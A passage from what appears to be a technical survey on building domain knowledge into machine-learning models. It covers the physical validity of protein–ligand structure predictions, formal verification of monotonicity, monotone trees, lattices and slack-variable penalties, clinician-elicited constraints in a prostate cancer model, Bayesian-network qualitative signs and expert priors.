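DiffDock fell from first place to third, and TankBind fell from third place to last. Among the learned programs, TankBind often got the ligand's handedness wrong, and Uni-Mol often predicted bonds of the wrong length. Gold and Vina largely avoid such faults because they rotate the ligand only about bonds that can turn, and their scoring penalises clashes with the protein.

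On 308 newer structures that were not in the learned programs' training data, Vina produced an accurate and valid pose in 58% of cases, Gold in 55% and DiffDock in 12%. Faulty chemistry accounts for only part of DiffDock's drop, much of which reflects poor generalisation to new proteins. The comparison also somewhat favoured the conventional programs, because they searched a region centred on the ligand's true position while DiffDock searched the whole protein. That makes the right place easier to find, but it doesn't explain why a learned program would stretch bonds or bend flat rings.

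Buttenschoen and colleagues then tried to repair the poses by energy minimisation, which shifts the ligand's atoms to reduce the energy given by a physical model of the forces between them. This made many more of the learned poses valid, and it also brought one Uni-Mol pose closer to the true position, from 2.0 Å away to 1.1 Å. DiffDock remained the best of the learned programs but still did worse than Gold and Vina.

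### Repairing a structure while the model generates it

Newer predictors such as AlphaFold 3 generate a structure by diffusion, starting from random atom positions and removing the randomness over many steps. They are much more accurate, but faults remain common. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, report that for 26% of the targets from CASP15, a structure-prediction contest, none of AlphaFold 3's five attempts was physically valid. Boltz-2, a similar model, produced at least one valid structure for 95% of the single-chain proteins in the PoseBusters collection but for only 50% of its multi-chain complexes. The figures for OpenFold-3 were 86% and 59%.

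A single attempt cannot do better than the best of five. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) reports a validity of 48% for AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters.

One remedy is steering, in which the program follows the gradient of penalties for clashes and distorted bonds at each step and favours the more promising of several candidate structures. In the tests by Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues, steering raised Boltz-2's validity to 100% on all five test sets, but it took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long and ran out of memory on nine targets. The Gauss-Seidel paper reports that steered models still failed sometimes, because steering encourages validity but does not guarantee it. Part of this disagreement may come from counting the best of five attempts, which hides occasional failures.

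Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. During the last 40 of 200 steps, their program pushes overlapping atoms apart and restores the ligand's geometry, moving atoms only a fraction of an ångström at a time. They tested applying this correction at different times on 134 targets for which Boltz-2 had produced at least one invalid structure. The accuracy score measures how closely the distances between nearby atoms match the experimental ones, and 1 is a perfect score.

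| When the program corrects the structure | Valid | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| During the last 40 steps | 100% | 0.81 |
| Only during the earlier, noisy steps | 2% | 0.81 |
| Once, after generation | 22% | 0.81 |
| Repeatedly, after generation | 90% | 0.79 |

Early corrections are useless because the random noise added at each step is about ten times larger than the corrections. In the last steps there is no new noise, and the network can adapt the rest of the structure to each correction. On the four targets that needed the most correction, the network undid about 92% of each change at the next step. The remainder accumulated, and the overlap in the network's uncorrected predictions fell by 80%. Running time stayed within 3.5% of the original.

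The method produced a valid structure for every target, though Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues note that this is an empirical result, not a guarantee. It did not make the predictions more accurate. On the PoseBusters complexes, validity rose from 50% to 100%, but the share of ligands within 2 Å of the right place stayed at 62%, so more than a third of these targets had a valid structure with the ligand in the wrong place.

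Accuracy and validity therefore need to be counted together. If 60% of a model's poses are accurate and 60% are valid, the share that are both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. *Blitz* (2026), a study of faster structure prediction, warns that readers can't calculate its success rate from its separate figures for accuracy and validity.

### Proving a rule for every input

All these checks examine particular predictions. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a model obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. The difference shows up even in a network with two units:

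f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1)

This function equals 2x between 0 and 1, and 3 − x beyond 1, so it rises and then falls. Tests between 0 and 1 will show only the rise, however many points they include.

To find this without testing points, one can let z₁ and z₂ be 1 when their units are on and 0 when they are off. The slope is then 2z₁ − 3z₂, which is 0 with both units off, 2 with only the first on, and −1 with both on. The second unit can't be on alone, since any x above 1 is also above 0. The lowest possible slope is therefore −1, and the function is not monotonic.

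Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, solve this problem with a mixed-integer solver, which finds the input and the switch settings with the lowest slope. If that slope is not negative, the network is monotonic over the whole range. They also show that testing one input at a time can miss violations. They trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending, with a penalty for negative slopes on the inputs that should only raise the score. Around one person's record, the predicted risk rose with each of these inputs when the others stayed fixed, but the solver found a way to raise it by lowering several of them together.

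A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ switch settings, so solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying them one by one. They calculate a rough bound for a whole range of inputs and divide the range only if the bound is too weak. Suppose the task is to prove that f is never negative between 0 and 2.

1. Over the whole range, the first term is at least 0 and the second subtracts at most 3. This gives a lower bound of −3, which proves nothing.
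2. The solver splits the range at 1. Between 0 and 1 the second term is zero, so f is at least 0 and this half is finished. Between 1 and 2, the first term is at least 2 and the second subtracts at most 3, for a bound of −1.
3. The solver splits the unfinished half at 1.5. The bounds are now 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 3 − 3 = 0, which completes the proof.

Liu and colleagues report that exact answers become impractical at around 1,000 switches. A solver that stops early still gives a valid bound, which may be enough. For deeper networks, they check two layers at a time. This can reject a network that is monotonic overall, because applying one decreasing function after another gives an increasing one. They therefore train every pair of layers to be monotonic, and increase the penalty for violations until the network passes.

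### Where the solvers stop

An annual competition tests current verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property of the output and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

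That success rate of 94% depends on the choice of problems. Many concern only whether small changes to one input, such as slightly brighter pixels, can change the network's answer. In one set of 200 problems about vision transformers, both networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The winner settled 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers trained to be robust, a set chosen to include many difficult problems.

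Tools can check whether small networks follow rules that come from prior knowledge. Seven tools settled all 62 problems about networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component, some of which required monotonicity near a given sensor reading. Three tools settled all 12 problems that required safety properties of a control system to hold throughout its range of states. Those networks had at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

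Physical equations are harder to verify because a proof for a physics-informed network has to bound the equation's residual everywhere between the collocation points, and the residual contains derivatives of the network. The closest case in the competition involves networks that predict how to run a power grid. The tools must bound the worst violation of rules such as the balance of power at each point of the grid, and this calculation includes sines and cosines as well as the network.

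A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. SobolBox accepts a property if an extensive search from sampled points finds no violation, and it was wrong on two of 21 problems about image generators. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

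### Comparing a model's explanations with published findings

A model can obey every rule about its outputs and still rely on the wrong relations, as with the reasoning shortcuts in logic-based systems. Researchers can check for this by estimating which relations the model uses and comparing them with what is known. *XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this comparison for a network that estimates people's ages from brain scans. The data were 1,297 scans of 613 people aged about 50 to 84. Each scan, taken at rest, records how closely the activity in each of 81 brain regions is related to the activity in every other.

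1. The researchers train the network from five random starting points and measure, for example, how the predicted age responds to each connection. They keep only relations that recur across the runs and agree with the network's actual behaviour.
2. For each relation, the system writes a neutral question, such as how a certain connection changes with age. The question leaves out the direction found in the network, so that the search does not simply look for confirmation.
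3. An AI agent searches the literature and checks the evidence, which a program converts into a range of permitted values. If the network's value is +0.12 and the evidence rules out a positive relation, the new target is 0, the nearest permitted value.
4. Further training penalises the distance from the target. The new network replaces the old one only if the relation moves towards the target without much loss of accuracy or much change in other relations. The cycle then starts again.

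If the literature supports only part of a claim, the system is meant to enforce only that part. It found good evidence that connections involving the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, two regions at the back of the brain, are linked with ageing, but not of the link's direction. It therefore made the network rely more on these connections without specifying whether they should raise or lower the prediction.

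The table compares the network after six rounds to the original network and two controls. Explanations count as confirmed if they reappear on new data.

| Version | Average error (years) | Explanations confirmed | Intended changes achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4.54 | 40% | – |
| Randomly chosen targets | 4.46 | 54% | 53% |
| Targets in the opposite direction | 4.62 | 47% | 51% |
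| Full system | 4.38 | 65% | 84% |

Random targets produced about half of the improvement in accuracy, so much of it probably comes from the extra constraints and not from the literature. The full system's remaining advantage is about four weeks of age, which is less than the typical variation between runs with random targets. There is stronger evidence that the system changes the relations it is meant to change, but this doesn't show that the changes are scientifically right.

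One reviewer audited 37 of the literature checks and accepted 32 of the revisions. The reviewer agreed with the scope of the evidence in only 23 of 33 cases. The disagreements arose mainly because the system turned findings about a broad brain area into constraints on specific connections. All the scans came from one study, and Qiao and colleagues caution that agreement with published knowledge is not causal or clinical validation.

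*Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* points out that researchers usually have no ground truth for how a model reaches its decisions, so a plausible explanation may still be wrong. If a network has found a real relation that contradicts the literature, this procedure will train it away.

### What late checks miss

A check finds only the faults that someone has specified. The perfect scores for corrected protein structures cover the ligand's geometry and clashes between chains, but not strain from twisted bonds, the shape of the backbone or the position of hydrogen atoms. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues acknowledge this, and their separate tests of bond geometry, energy and packing found almost no new damage.

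Rejection can also discard useful predictions. TankBind placed 50 of the 85 ligands in the Astex set within 2 Å, but only five of those poses passed every check. A strict filter would discard the other 45, although a chemist might have repaired some. Filtering can also remove the predictions that are hardest to replace. With five attempts per target, a filter would leave Boltz-2 without an answer for 5% of the single-chain proteins in PoseBusters and for half of the complexes.

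A check becomes less informative when a team repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team tests each of 20 versions on 100 cases, and every version breaks a rule 3% of the time. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no violations, but if the results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. The team might choose that version and report a violation rate of zero.

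Training or steering towards a check can have a similar effect. The COMPAS network was trained with a penalty for falling slopes and looked monotonic in simple plots, but it still had a counterexample to monotonicity. In one case reported by Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues, steering made all five of Boltz-2's attempts converge on the same physically valid but incorrect pose. A user who took their validity and agreement as signs of reliability would have been misled. It is safer to keep some test cases and rules out of training and selection, and to use them only to check the final model.

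## Encoding directions, shapes and rough ranges that experts know

Much expert knowledge lacks the exact formulas that conservation laws and symmetries have. A doctor may know that a more advanced tumour lowers a patient's chance of survival, but not by how much. Such knowledge can still be expressed as conditions on a model f.

| What an expert says | Condition on the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
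| More of x means more of the output | ∂f/∂x ≥ 0 | The risk of dying rises with age |
| The effect of x levels off | ∂f/∂x ≥ 0 and ∂²f/∂x² ≤ 0 | Extra fertiliser raises the yield less and less |
| The output lies roughly here | l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for x in some region | Heavy pistons take about 0.6 seconds per cycle |

Translating an expert's statement into inequalities changes its meaning. The condition for levelling off also permits a straight line, which never levels off. But the conditions can't accommodate the exceptions that experts usually allow, because an inequality on a slope must hold at every value of x and for every combination of the other inputs. For example, "warmer water is lighter" works well for a lake in summer but is false below 4 °C.

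An expert who says "all else being equal" means everything that matters, but a model can hold only its other inputs fixed. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. If 80% of treated patients but only 20% of untreated patients are severe cases, then 59% of treated patients survive, compared with 80% of untreated patients. A model without data on severity therefore predicts best if survival falls with treatment. Requiring it to follow the doctor's rule that treatment raises survival would make its predictions worse, even though the rule is true.

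### Enforcing a direction

Monotonicity is easy to guarantee in a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the cases at a threshold and gives each final group one prediction. Suppose predicted survival must not rise with tumour stage. Before splitting between stages 2 and 3, the program that builds the tree calculates the prediction for each side and rejects the split if the later stages would get the higher survival. Further splits could still undo the order, so the program also limits their predictions. If the two sides predict 0.8 and 0.6, every group later formed on the early-stage side must predict at least 0.7, the midpoint, and every group on the other side at most 0.7. XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many trees, applies these rules to each tree, so the sum can't rise with stage either.

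In a neural network, the output can't fall as an input rises if the activation functions are increasing and no weight between that input and the output is negative. In the earlier verification example, 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1), changing the weight −3 to +3 removes the fall beyond x = 1 but makes the function steeper there. With units of the form max(0, z) and no negative weights, the slope can't decrease as x rises, so the network can't level off after rising. Adding mirrored units, −max(0, −z), allows it to. For example, 2 − 2·max(0, 1 − x) rises to 2 at x = 1 and stays there.

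A lattice model stores values at the corners of a grid and interpolates between them. The small example below predicts survival from age a and stage s, both rescaled from 0 to 1.

| | Early stage (s = 0) | Late stage (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Young (a = 0) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Old (a = 1) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

f(a, s) = 0.9(1 − a)(1 − s) + 0.6(1 − a)s + 0.7a(1 − s) + 0.3as

In the middle of the grid, f is the average of the corners, 0.625. The slope with respect to stage is −0.3(1 − a) − 0.4a, which is a weighted average of the differences along the two rows. If neither difference is positive, the slope can't be positive anywhere. Four inequalities between neighbouring corners therefore guarantee the direction of each input's effect over the whole grid. But a lattice with k inputs has at least 2^k corners, which is 512 for nine inputs and more than 8 million for 23, so larger models combine many small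 lattices.

The most flexible option is a penalty on the slope, such as the average of max(0, −∂f/∂x) over many sampled points. It works with any differentiable network and extends to curvature, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will satisfy the constraint.

Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, propose a variant that fits a straight line to the network's predictions and penalises the network wherever its predictions rise less than the line does. The penalty measures departures from a straight line more than departures from monotonicity. A curve that rises and levels off is penalised, while a straight falling line is not, because the formula doesn't require the fitted slope to be positive. On data about taxi-like rides in Chicago, the best penalty weight lowered the squared error in 19 of 20 combinations of network and input. But the errors varied erratically from one weight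 to another. One network had an error of 14.4 without the penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4, so picking the best of five weights would probably have lowered the error somewhat by chance.

### Violations between the sampled points

As in physics-informed networks, a rule can hold at every sampled point but fail between them. For example, suppose the rule is that a function must never decrease, and the model learns f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(20πx), whose slope is 1 + π cos(20πx). At x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the slope is 4.14, so a penalty on negative slopes is zero if it samples only these points. Halfway between them the slope is −2.14, which breaks the rule.

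Sampling new points at every step helps with this, but *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) describes a further problem called drift. Once the network satisfies the constraint at a point, the penalty there has zero gradient. The next steps towards a better fit can push the slope below zero again, and the penalty takes effect only after this happens. Lagrange multipliers have a similar weakness, since a multiplier falls to zero where the constraint has slack.

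Their remedy is a second network, the neural slack variable. Let c(x) be the quantity that must not be negative, here the slope. The second network's output s(x) passes through a formula that can produce only positive numbers, and training adds this term to the loss:

average over sampled points of ½ × (c(x) − s(x))²

Suppose the slope at some point is 0.2 and the second network's output, s, is 0.5. An ordinary penalty would be zero, but this term still pulls the slope up and s down. If the second network could match every permitted slope exactly, the pull would disappear and the method would reduce to an ordinary squared penalty. The method works because the second network is too small to match the slope perfectly. Its output is also smooth, which helps keep the slope from swinging between the sampled points.

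Wiedemann and colleagues first tested the method on 100 noisy measurements of a curve that rises except for a slight dip in the middle, where the data contradict the rule that the curve must rise. They checked the slope at 200 points during training and at 10,000 during evaluation, and repeated every method 100 times.

| Method | Average error on the training data | Violation rate | Runs with no violation |
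|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.078 | 24% | 0 |
| Penalty | 0.092 | 0.6% | 2 |
| Lagrangian | 0.091 | 2.0% | 2 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.093 | 0.5% | 73 |
| Neural slack variable | 0.096 | 0 | 100 |
| Monotone architecture | 0.085 | 0 | 100 |

With the penalty, the worst negative slope averaged only −0.0003, compared with −1.2 for the unconstrained network. In a second test with a more flexible network, it averaged −0.38, even though the penalty at the sampled points had almost vanished. The slack-variable method again had no violations, and its error was 0.071, compared with 0.081 for the monotone architecture. Wiedemann and colleagues count the lower error as an advantage, but these errors are on the training data and the measurement noise has an average size of about 0.08, so a lower error may just mean that the network fitted more of the noise. The unconstrained flexible network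 fitted nearly all of it, with an error of about one millionth.

A test with no data to fit supports the drift explanation. The network only had to satisfy constraints, by finding a function that certifies a control system as safe. With the ordinary penalty, it satisfied them within about 2,000 steps and continued to do so, since nothing pushed it away. The slack variable did worse in this test, succeeding only when its layers had 8, 16 or 32 units.

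More inputs also make the method less reliable, because the same number of sampled points has to cover a much larger space. When a function had to curve upwards in every direction, the slack-variable method had no violations in all five runs with two inputs and in three of five with three inputs, but every run with four or five inputs had violations. An architecture that can represent only such functions never broke the rule, though it fitted the data less closely with two and three inputs.

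The main application was option prices, where even a small violation can be harmful because prices with the wrong slope or curvature across expiry dates and strike prices can let a trader make a riskless profit. Wiedemann and colleagues trained one network on 251 daily sets of Nasdaq-100 option prices and used it to generate new ones. Violations occurred at 0.05% of the points on the generated price surfaces with the penalty and at 0.15% with a neural version of the augmented Lagrangian. The slack variable left no violations and had the lowest fitting error. This is good evidence for using the slack variable on a problem where no satisfactory architecture guarantees the constraints, as monotone networks do for monotonicity. Where such an architecture exists, Wiedemann and colleagues recommend it as the default, because checking the constraints on a dense grid doesn't prove that they hold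 between the grid points.

### Doctors' expectations about prostate cancer

Elicitation is a structured procedure for putting an expert's judgement into a usable form. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) elicited directions of effect and then tested what they added. The data came from a US cancer registry and covered 85,432 men who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 and 2005 and had surgery or radiation. The models used 23 inputs to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the patients were.

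Five clinicians answered a survey that asked how an increase in each input would change the chance of survival if the other inputs stayed the same. The researchers kept the inputs for which a majority expected the effect to have the same direction across the input's whole range, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. Nine inputs remained, and an increase in any of them was expected to lower the chance of survival: age, other illnesses, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look, and four measures of the cancer's stage.

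To check whether a model met these expectations, Vallon and colleagues set every test patient's stage to the same value, averaged the predicted survival, and repeated this for each stage. Even with 68,345 training patients, the unconstrained XGBoost model still predicted that survival would sometimes rise with stage, PSA or cell grade, including at values with plenty of data. The constrained model removed these rises. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died.

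They also trained both models on 18 smaller sample sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The constrained model was more accurate with 100 and 200 patients. From 300 upwards the two were equally accurate, although their predictions for individual patients still differed. When the researchers reversed all nine directions, accuracy was significantly worse at every sample size. This shows that constraints with the wrong directions can do harm, but it can't confirm each of the nine, because one wrong direction among eight right ones might have little effect on accuracy.

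One of the nine is also hard to interpret. The model receives a patient's overall stage group and separate scores for the tumour, the lymph nodes and distant spread, but doctors largely derive the stage group from those three scores. The survey therefore asked about a change that clinicians rarely see, in which the stage group rises while the three scores stay the same.

A randomised experiment then tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model. For each of 36 patients, six clinicians compared two bar charts, one from each model, and chose the better prediction. The charts appeared in random order and showed the SHAP values of the five inputs that had influenced the prediction most. SHAP values divide a prediction into a contribution from each input. The models were trained on 400 patients, a size at which they were equally accurate, and the researchers picked pairs of models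 whose SHAP values differed a lot.

The clinicians showed no overall preference, choosing the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%). Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose. Vallon and colleagues emphasise that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two charts differed more, with the odds rising by about a third for each unit of distance (p = 0.031). They conclude that doctors' preferences could eventually help to train such models.

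That seems optimistic. If clinicians favoured the constrained model when the charts differed a lot but had no preference overall, they must have leaned towards the other model when the charts were similar. The task may also have been unsuitable. Each chart showed a single patient with only their actual values, but a model's violation of a known direction appears only when its predictions are compared across different values of an input.

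The study doesn't report how much the clinicians disagreed or how the five survey answers split, so a majority could be as narrow as three to two. Only one clinician saw each patient in the experiment, so the results can't show whether two clinicians would have made the same choice.

### Rough ranges as landmarks

Experts may also know roughly what output to expect in different situations. Dai, Pedrycz and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks*, represent such knowledge as pairs of regions, one for the inputs and one for the output, both with gradual edges. A landmark might state that heavy pistons with a small surface take about 0.6 seconds per cycle. For an output range with centre c and width σ, a prediction y matches to the degree

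B(y) = exp(−(y − c)² / σ²)

Each range also has a specificity between 0 and 1, which is higher for narrower ranges. The knowledge term in the loss adds up, for many unlabelled inputs,

A(x) × (1 − specificity × B(y))²

where A(x) is the degree to which the input belongs to the landmark's region. The full loss is λ times the error on the measurements plus (1 − λ) times the knowledge term.

With a centre of 0.6, a width of 0.1 and a specificity of 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.50 for a prediction of 0.7. At 0.9 the penalty is almost exactly 1 and hardly changes if the prediction moves a little, so a landmark has almost no effect on a prediction that is far off. Other landmarks with overlapping ranges have to bring it closer.

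Dai and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In one, a network was trained on 1,000 measurements from a small window of a single chemical spill, then used to predict the chemical's concentration at any place and time. The test covered many spills that differed in the amount of chemical and how fast it spread. The table gives average test errors over ten runs.

| Where and when the measurements were taken | Measurements only | With 40 landmarks |
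|---|---|---|
| Middle distance, 15–25 seconds | 7.68 | 7.26 |
| Far from the first spill, 5–15 seconds | 7.30 | 6.83 |
| Far from the first spill, 35–45 seconds | 8.29 | 6.09 |
| Middle distance, 20–30 seconds | 7.80 | 7.51 |

Landmarks helped in all four cases, but in two of them the network with landmarks still had a higher error than always predicting the average concentration, which gave an error of 7.06. The results were better for the other system, where the task is to predict a piston's cycle time from its weight and surface area, and 25 landmarks reduced the error by 32% to 48%.

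A program, not an expert, built these landmarks from simulated examples with known outputs across the whole range of inputs, using 20,000 examples for the spills. The network without landmarks had no access to that information. In the window with the largest gain, a simpler method that turned the same landmarks into one target value per input reached an error of 6.36, achieving 87% of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing the rough outputs elsewhere in the input range, and less from how that knowledge was expressed.

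For the main results, Dai and colleagues also chose λ using simulated outputs from the whole range. This matters less, because a rule that needed no such outputs kept 83% to 98% of the gain. They then shifted or deleted landmarks at random, and the network still outperformed the one without landmarks in 35 of 36 conditions. An expert's errors are unlikely to be so random. Someone who overestimates every concentration would shift all the ranges in the same direction, so neighbouring landmarks could not compensate.

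### Signs in Bayesian networks

Directions have a longer history in Bayesian networks, which represent a problem as variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows lead to it. In *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences* (2012, first published in 2005), Feelders and van der Gaag note that experts can draw the arrows fairly easily but struggle to fill in the tables. Experts are more comfortable saying whether one thing makes another more or less likely.

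Such a statement is called a qualitative influence. For yes-or-no variables, a positive influence of A on Y means that

P(Y | A, others) ≥ P(Y | not A, others)

for every combination of the other parents. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2013) points out that this is far weaker than a full table, since it only puts some of the probabilities in order.

If Y has more than two levels, A is usually said to have a positive influence on Y if raising A never increases the probability that Y is at or below any given level. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) takes this definition from Michael Wellman's 1990 work. It is stricter than requiring a higher average. Suppose raising A changes the probabilities of low, medium and high risk from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.55, 0.1 and 0.35. The average risk rises, but so does the probability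 of low risk, so A does not have a positive influence on risk.

*Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge in the Learning of Conditional Probabilities of Bayesian Networks* (2013) combines these signs with standard learning algorithms, which requires numerical optimisation. For yes-or-no variables, Feelders and van der Gaag found a direct method. It starts with the observed proportions p and finds the permitted probabilities q that minimise

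Σ n × (q − p)²

where n is the number of cases behind each proportion. The result is also the permitted table that makes the data most probable.

In their example, an outcome has three possible causes, here called A, B and C. The expert says that A makes the outcome more likely, and that C makes it less likely when A is absent but makes no difference when A is present and B is absent. The table shows the cases without B.

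| | C absent | C present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 4 of 10 (0.40), stays 0.40 | 1 of 5 (0.20), stays 0.20 |
| A present | 6 of 18 (0.33), becomes 0.43 | 4 of 5 (0.80), becomes 0.43 |

C must make no difference in the bottom row, so the method pools that row's 23 cases. The outcome occurred in 10 of them, which gives an estimate of 0.43. Pooling also corrects the left column, where the outcome had been less common with A than without it. The 0.80 estimate changes more than the 0.33 estimate because it was based on only five cases.

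Among cases with B present and C absent, the outcome occurred in 10 of 20 without A (0.50) and in 2 of 5 with A (0.40), which contradicts the expert's rule. Pooling the two groups gives both the same estimate, 12 of 25, or 0.48. The pooled estimates satisfy the rule only by giving A no effect.

Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) doubt that an expert would want this. Their paper, *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, which also first appeared in 2005, adds a margin that requires A to change the probabilities by at least a small amount. They assigned directions to networks for five datasets, including diabetes and car mileage, using common knowledge and earlier publications without looking at the data. The constraints improved accuracy most with very small training sets, such as those with fewer than ten examples. They started with ten datasets but dropped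 five because their networks had variables with 8 to 11 parents, which made the optimisation too difficult.

A later summary in *A new parameter Learning Method for Bayesian Networks with Qualitative Influences* (2012) also states that signs help when observations are few, and reports the argument that experts are more likely to accept a network that respects their signs. Vallon's experiment with doctors gives this argument little support, though it concerned only single predictions from another kind of model.

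### Interactions, exceptions and disagreement

Directions for single inputs leave open how the inputs combine. In the lattice example, a late stage lowers survival by 0.3 for the young and by 0.4 for the old, but the direction rules would equally allow the reverse. An expert who knows that stage matters more in old age has to state a further inequality:

f(old, late) − f(old, early) ≤ f(young, late) − f(young, early)

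Such statements are called synergies in qualitative networks, and *Belief Updating and Learning in Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2012) includes them alongside ordinary signs. Asking an expert about every pair of inputs takes many questions. Nine inputs form 36 pairs, and the expert may have a clear opinion about only a few of them.

Some influences reverse direction depending on the context. The older networks could only mark these as ambiguous. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (2012) notes that such signs typically lead to uninformative conclusions, and proposes situational signs, which give the direction that holds in the network's current state. The context-specific signs of Feelders and van der Gaag instead attach a fixed condition to the rule. Both methods need someone to know what makes the direction change. This is easy for water, where the rule "warmer water is less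 dense" needs only the condition "above 4 °C", but a doctor may know that a rule has exceptions without knowing which patients are the exceptions.

Disagreement between experts may indicate such a hidden condition, for instance if two doctors treat different kinds of patients. A majority vote hides the disagreement, because a three-to-two split produces the same absolute constraint as a unanimous answer. It would be safer to impose only the unanimous directions strictly and to penalize violations of the others. Altendorf and colleagues say that the proper solution is a preference that the data can revise, and that they used margins only because these were easier to compute. Choosing the strength of such a preference requires numbers from the experts or another source, such as a language model.

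Finally, all the experts may agree and be wrong. A plain direction constraint limits the damage because the model can still give the input no effect, as in the pooled estimate of 0.48. A margin removes this limit by forcing an effect in the wrong direction. One check is to remove the constraints one at a time and see whether the error on new cases falls. This check needs enough data to show the true direction, but in the prostate study the constraints improved accuracy only with samples as small as 100 or 200 patients. With so few cases, a wrong rule could easily pass the check.

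## Turning expert statements in words into numbers

The clinicians in the prostate cancer study gave only the direction of each effect, but experts can often also say roughly how large an effect is. A lake scientist might say that in a week one degree warmer than normal, the surface water usually warms by "somewhat less than a degree". That is too vague for a constraint, but a modeller can write it as a probability distribution and revise it with measurements.

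### A prior on a coefficient

A linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of its inputs, and the weights are called coefficients. In the example, the coefficient β is the number of degrees the water warms for each extra degree of air temperature. Before looking at the measurements, the modeller gives β a normal distribution, called the prior, with centre m and standard deviation τ. The less certain the expert is, the larger τ is. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the measurements to give a new distribution, the posterior.

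If the input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measurements contain random noise with variance σ², the centre of the posterior is

(n × b / σ² + m / τ²) / (n / σ² + 1 / τ²)

where b is the estimate from the n observations alone. This is a weighted average in which the prior counts as much as σ²/τ² observations. With σ² = 1 and τ = 0.1, it counts as much as 100. If the expert's centre is 0.7 and 25 observations suggest 0.4, the posterior centre is 0.64. If 400 observations suggest 0.4, it is 0.46.

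The same value of β minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty of (σ²/τ²) × (β − m)². Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, is the special case m = 0. An expert's prior is therefore a soft constraint that pulls the coefficient towards the expert's value, m, instead of towards zero.

### Getting a prior from a group of experts

Few experts think in standard deviations, so elicitation protocols ask for quantities that are easier to judge. One widely used protocol is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), by Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan.

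1. A facilitator defines the quantity precisely and gives the experts a summary of the evidence.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the probability.
3. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows them side by side. The experts explain why they differ.
4. The group agrees on one distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
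5. The facilitator points out what the distribution implies, and the group can revise it.

Suppose the group settles on a median of 0.7 and quartiles of 0.6 and 0.8. The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations from its centre, so τ is 0.1/0.674, or about 0.15. The chance that the water warms by more than 0.99 degrees per degree of air temperature is then about 2.5%. If the experts think this chance is too low, their quartiles were too close together.

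Having experts answer privately keeps one confident person from setting everyone's starting point, and asking for the extremes first discourages ranges that are too narrow. Neither measure removes the underlying biases. In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) list the usual complaints about medical experts: they are overconfident, give too much weight to memorable patients and research, and stay anchored in their early training. They also need coaching in probability and have little free time, so Evans and colleagues estimate that an elicitation takes weeks.

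### When a wrong prior still helps

A prior's centre is almost never exactly right. Let δ be the distance between the centre and the true coefficient. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, derive the expected squared error of the posterior centre:

(σ⁴δ² + nσ²τ⁴) / (σ² + nτ²)²

Without a prior, the expected squared error is σ²/n. Comparing the two shows that the prior helps, or at least does no harm, as long as

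n × (δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

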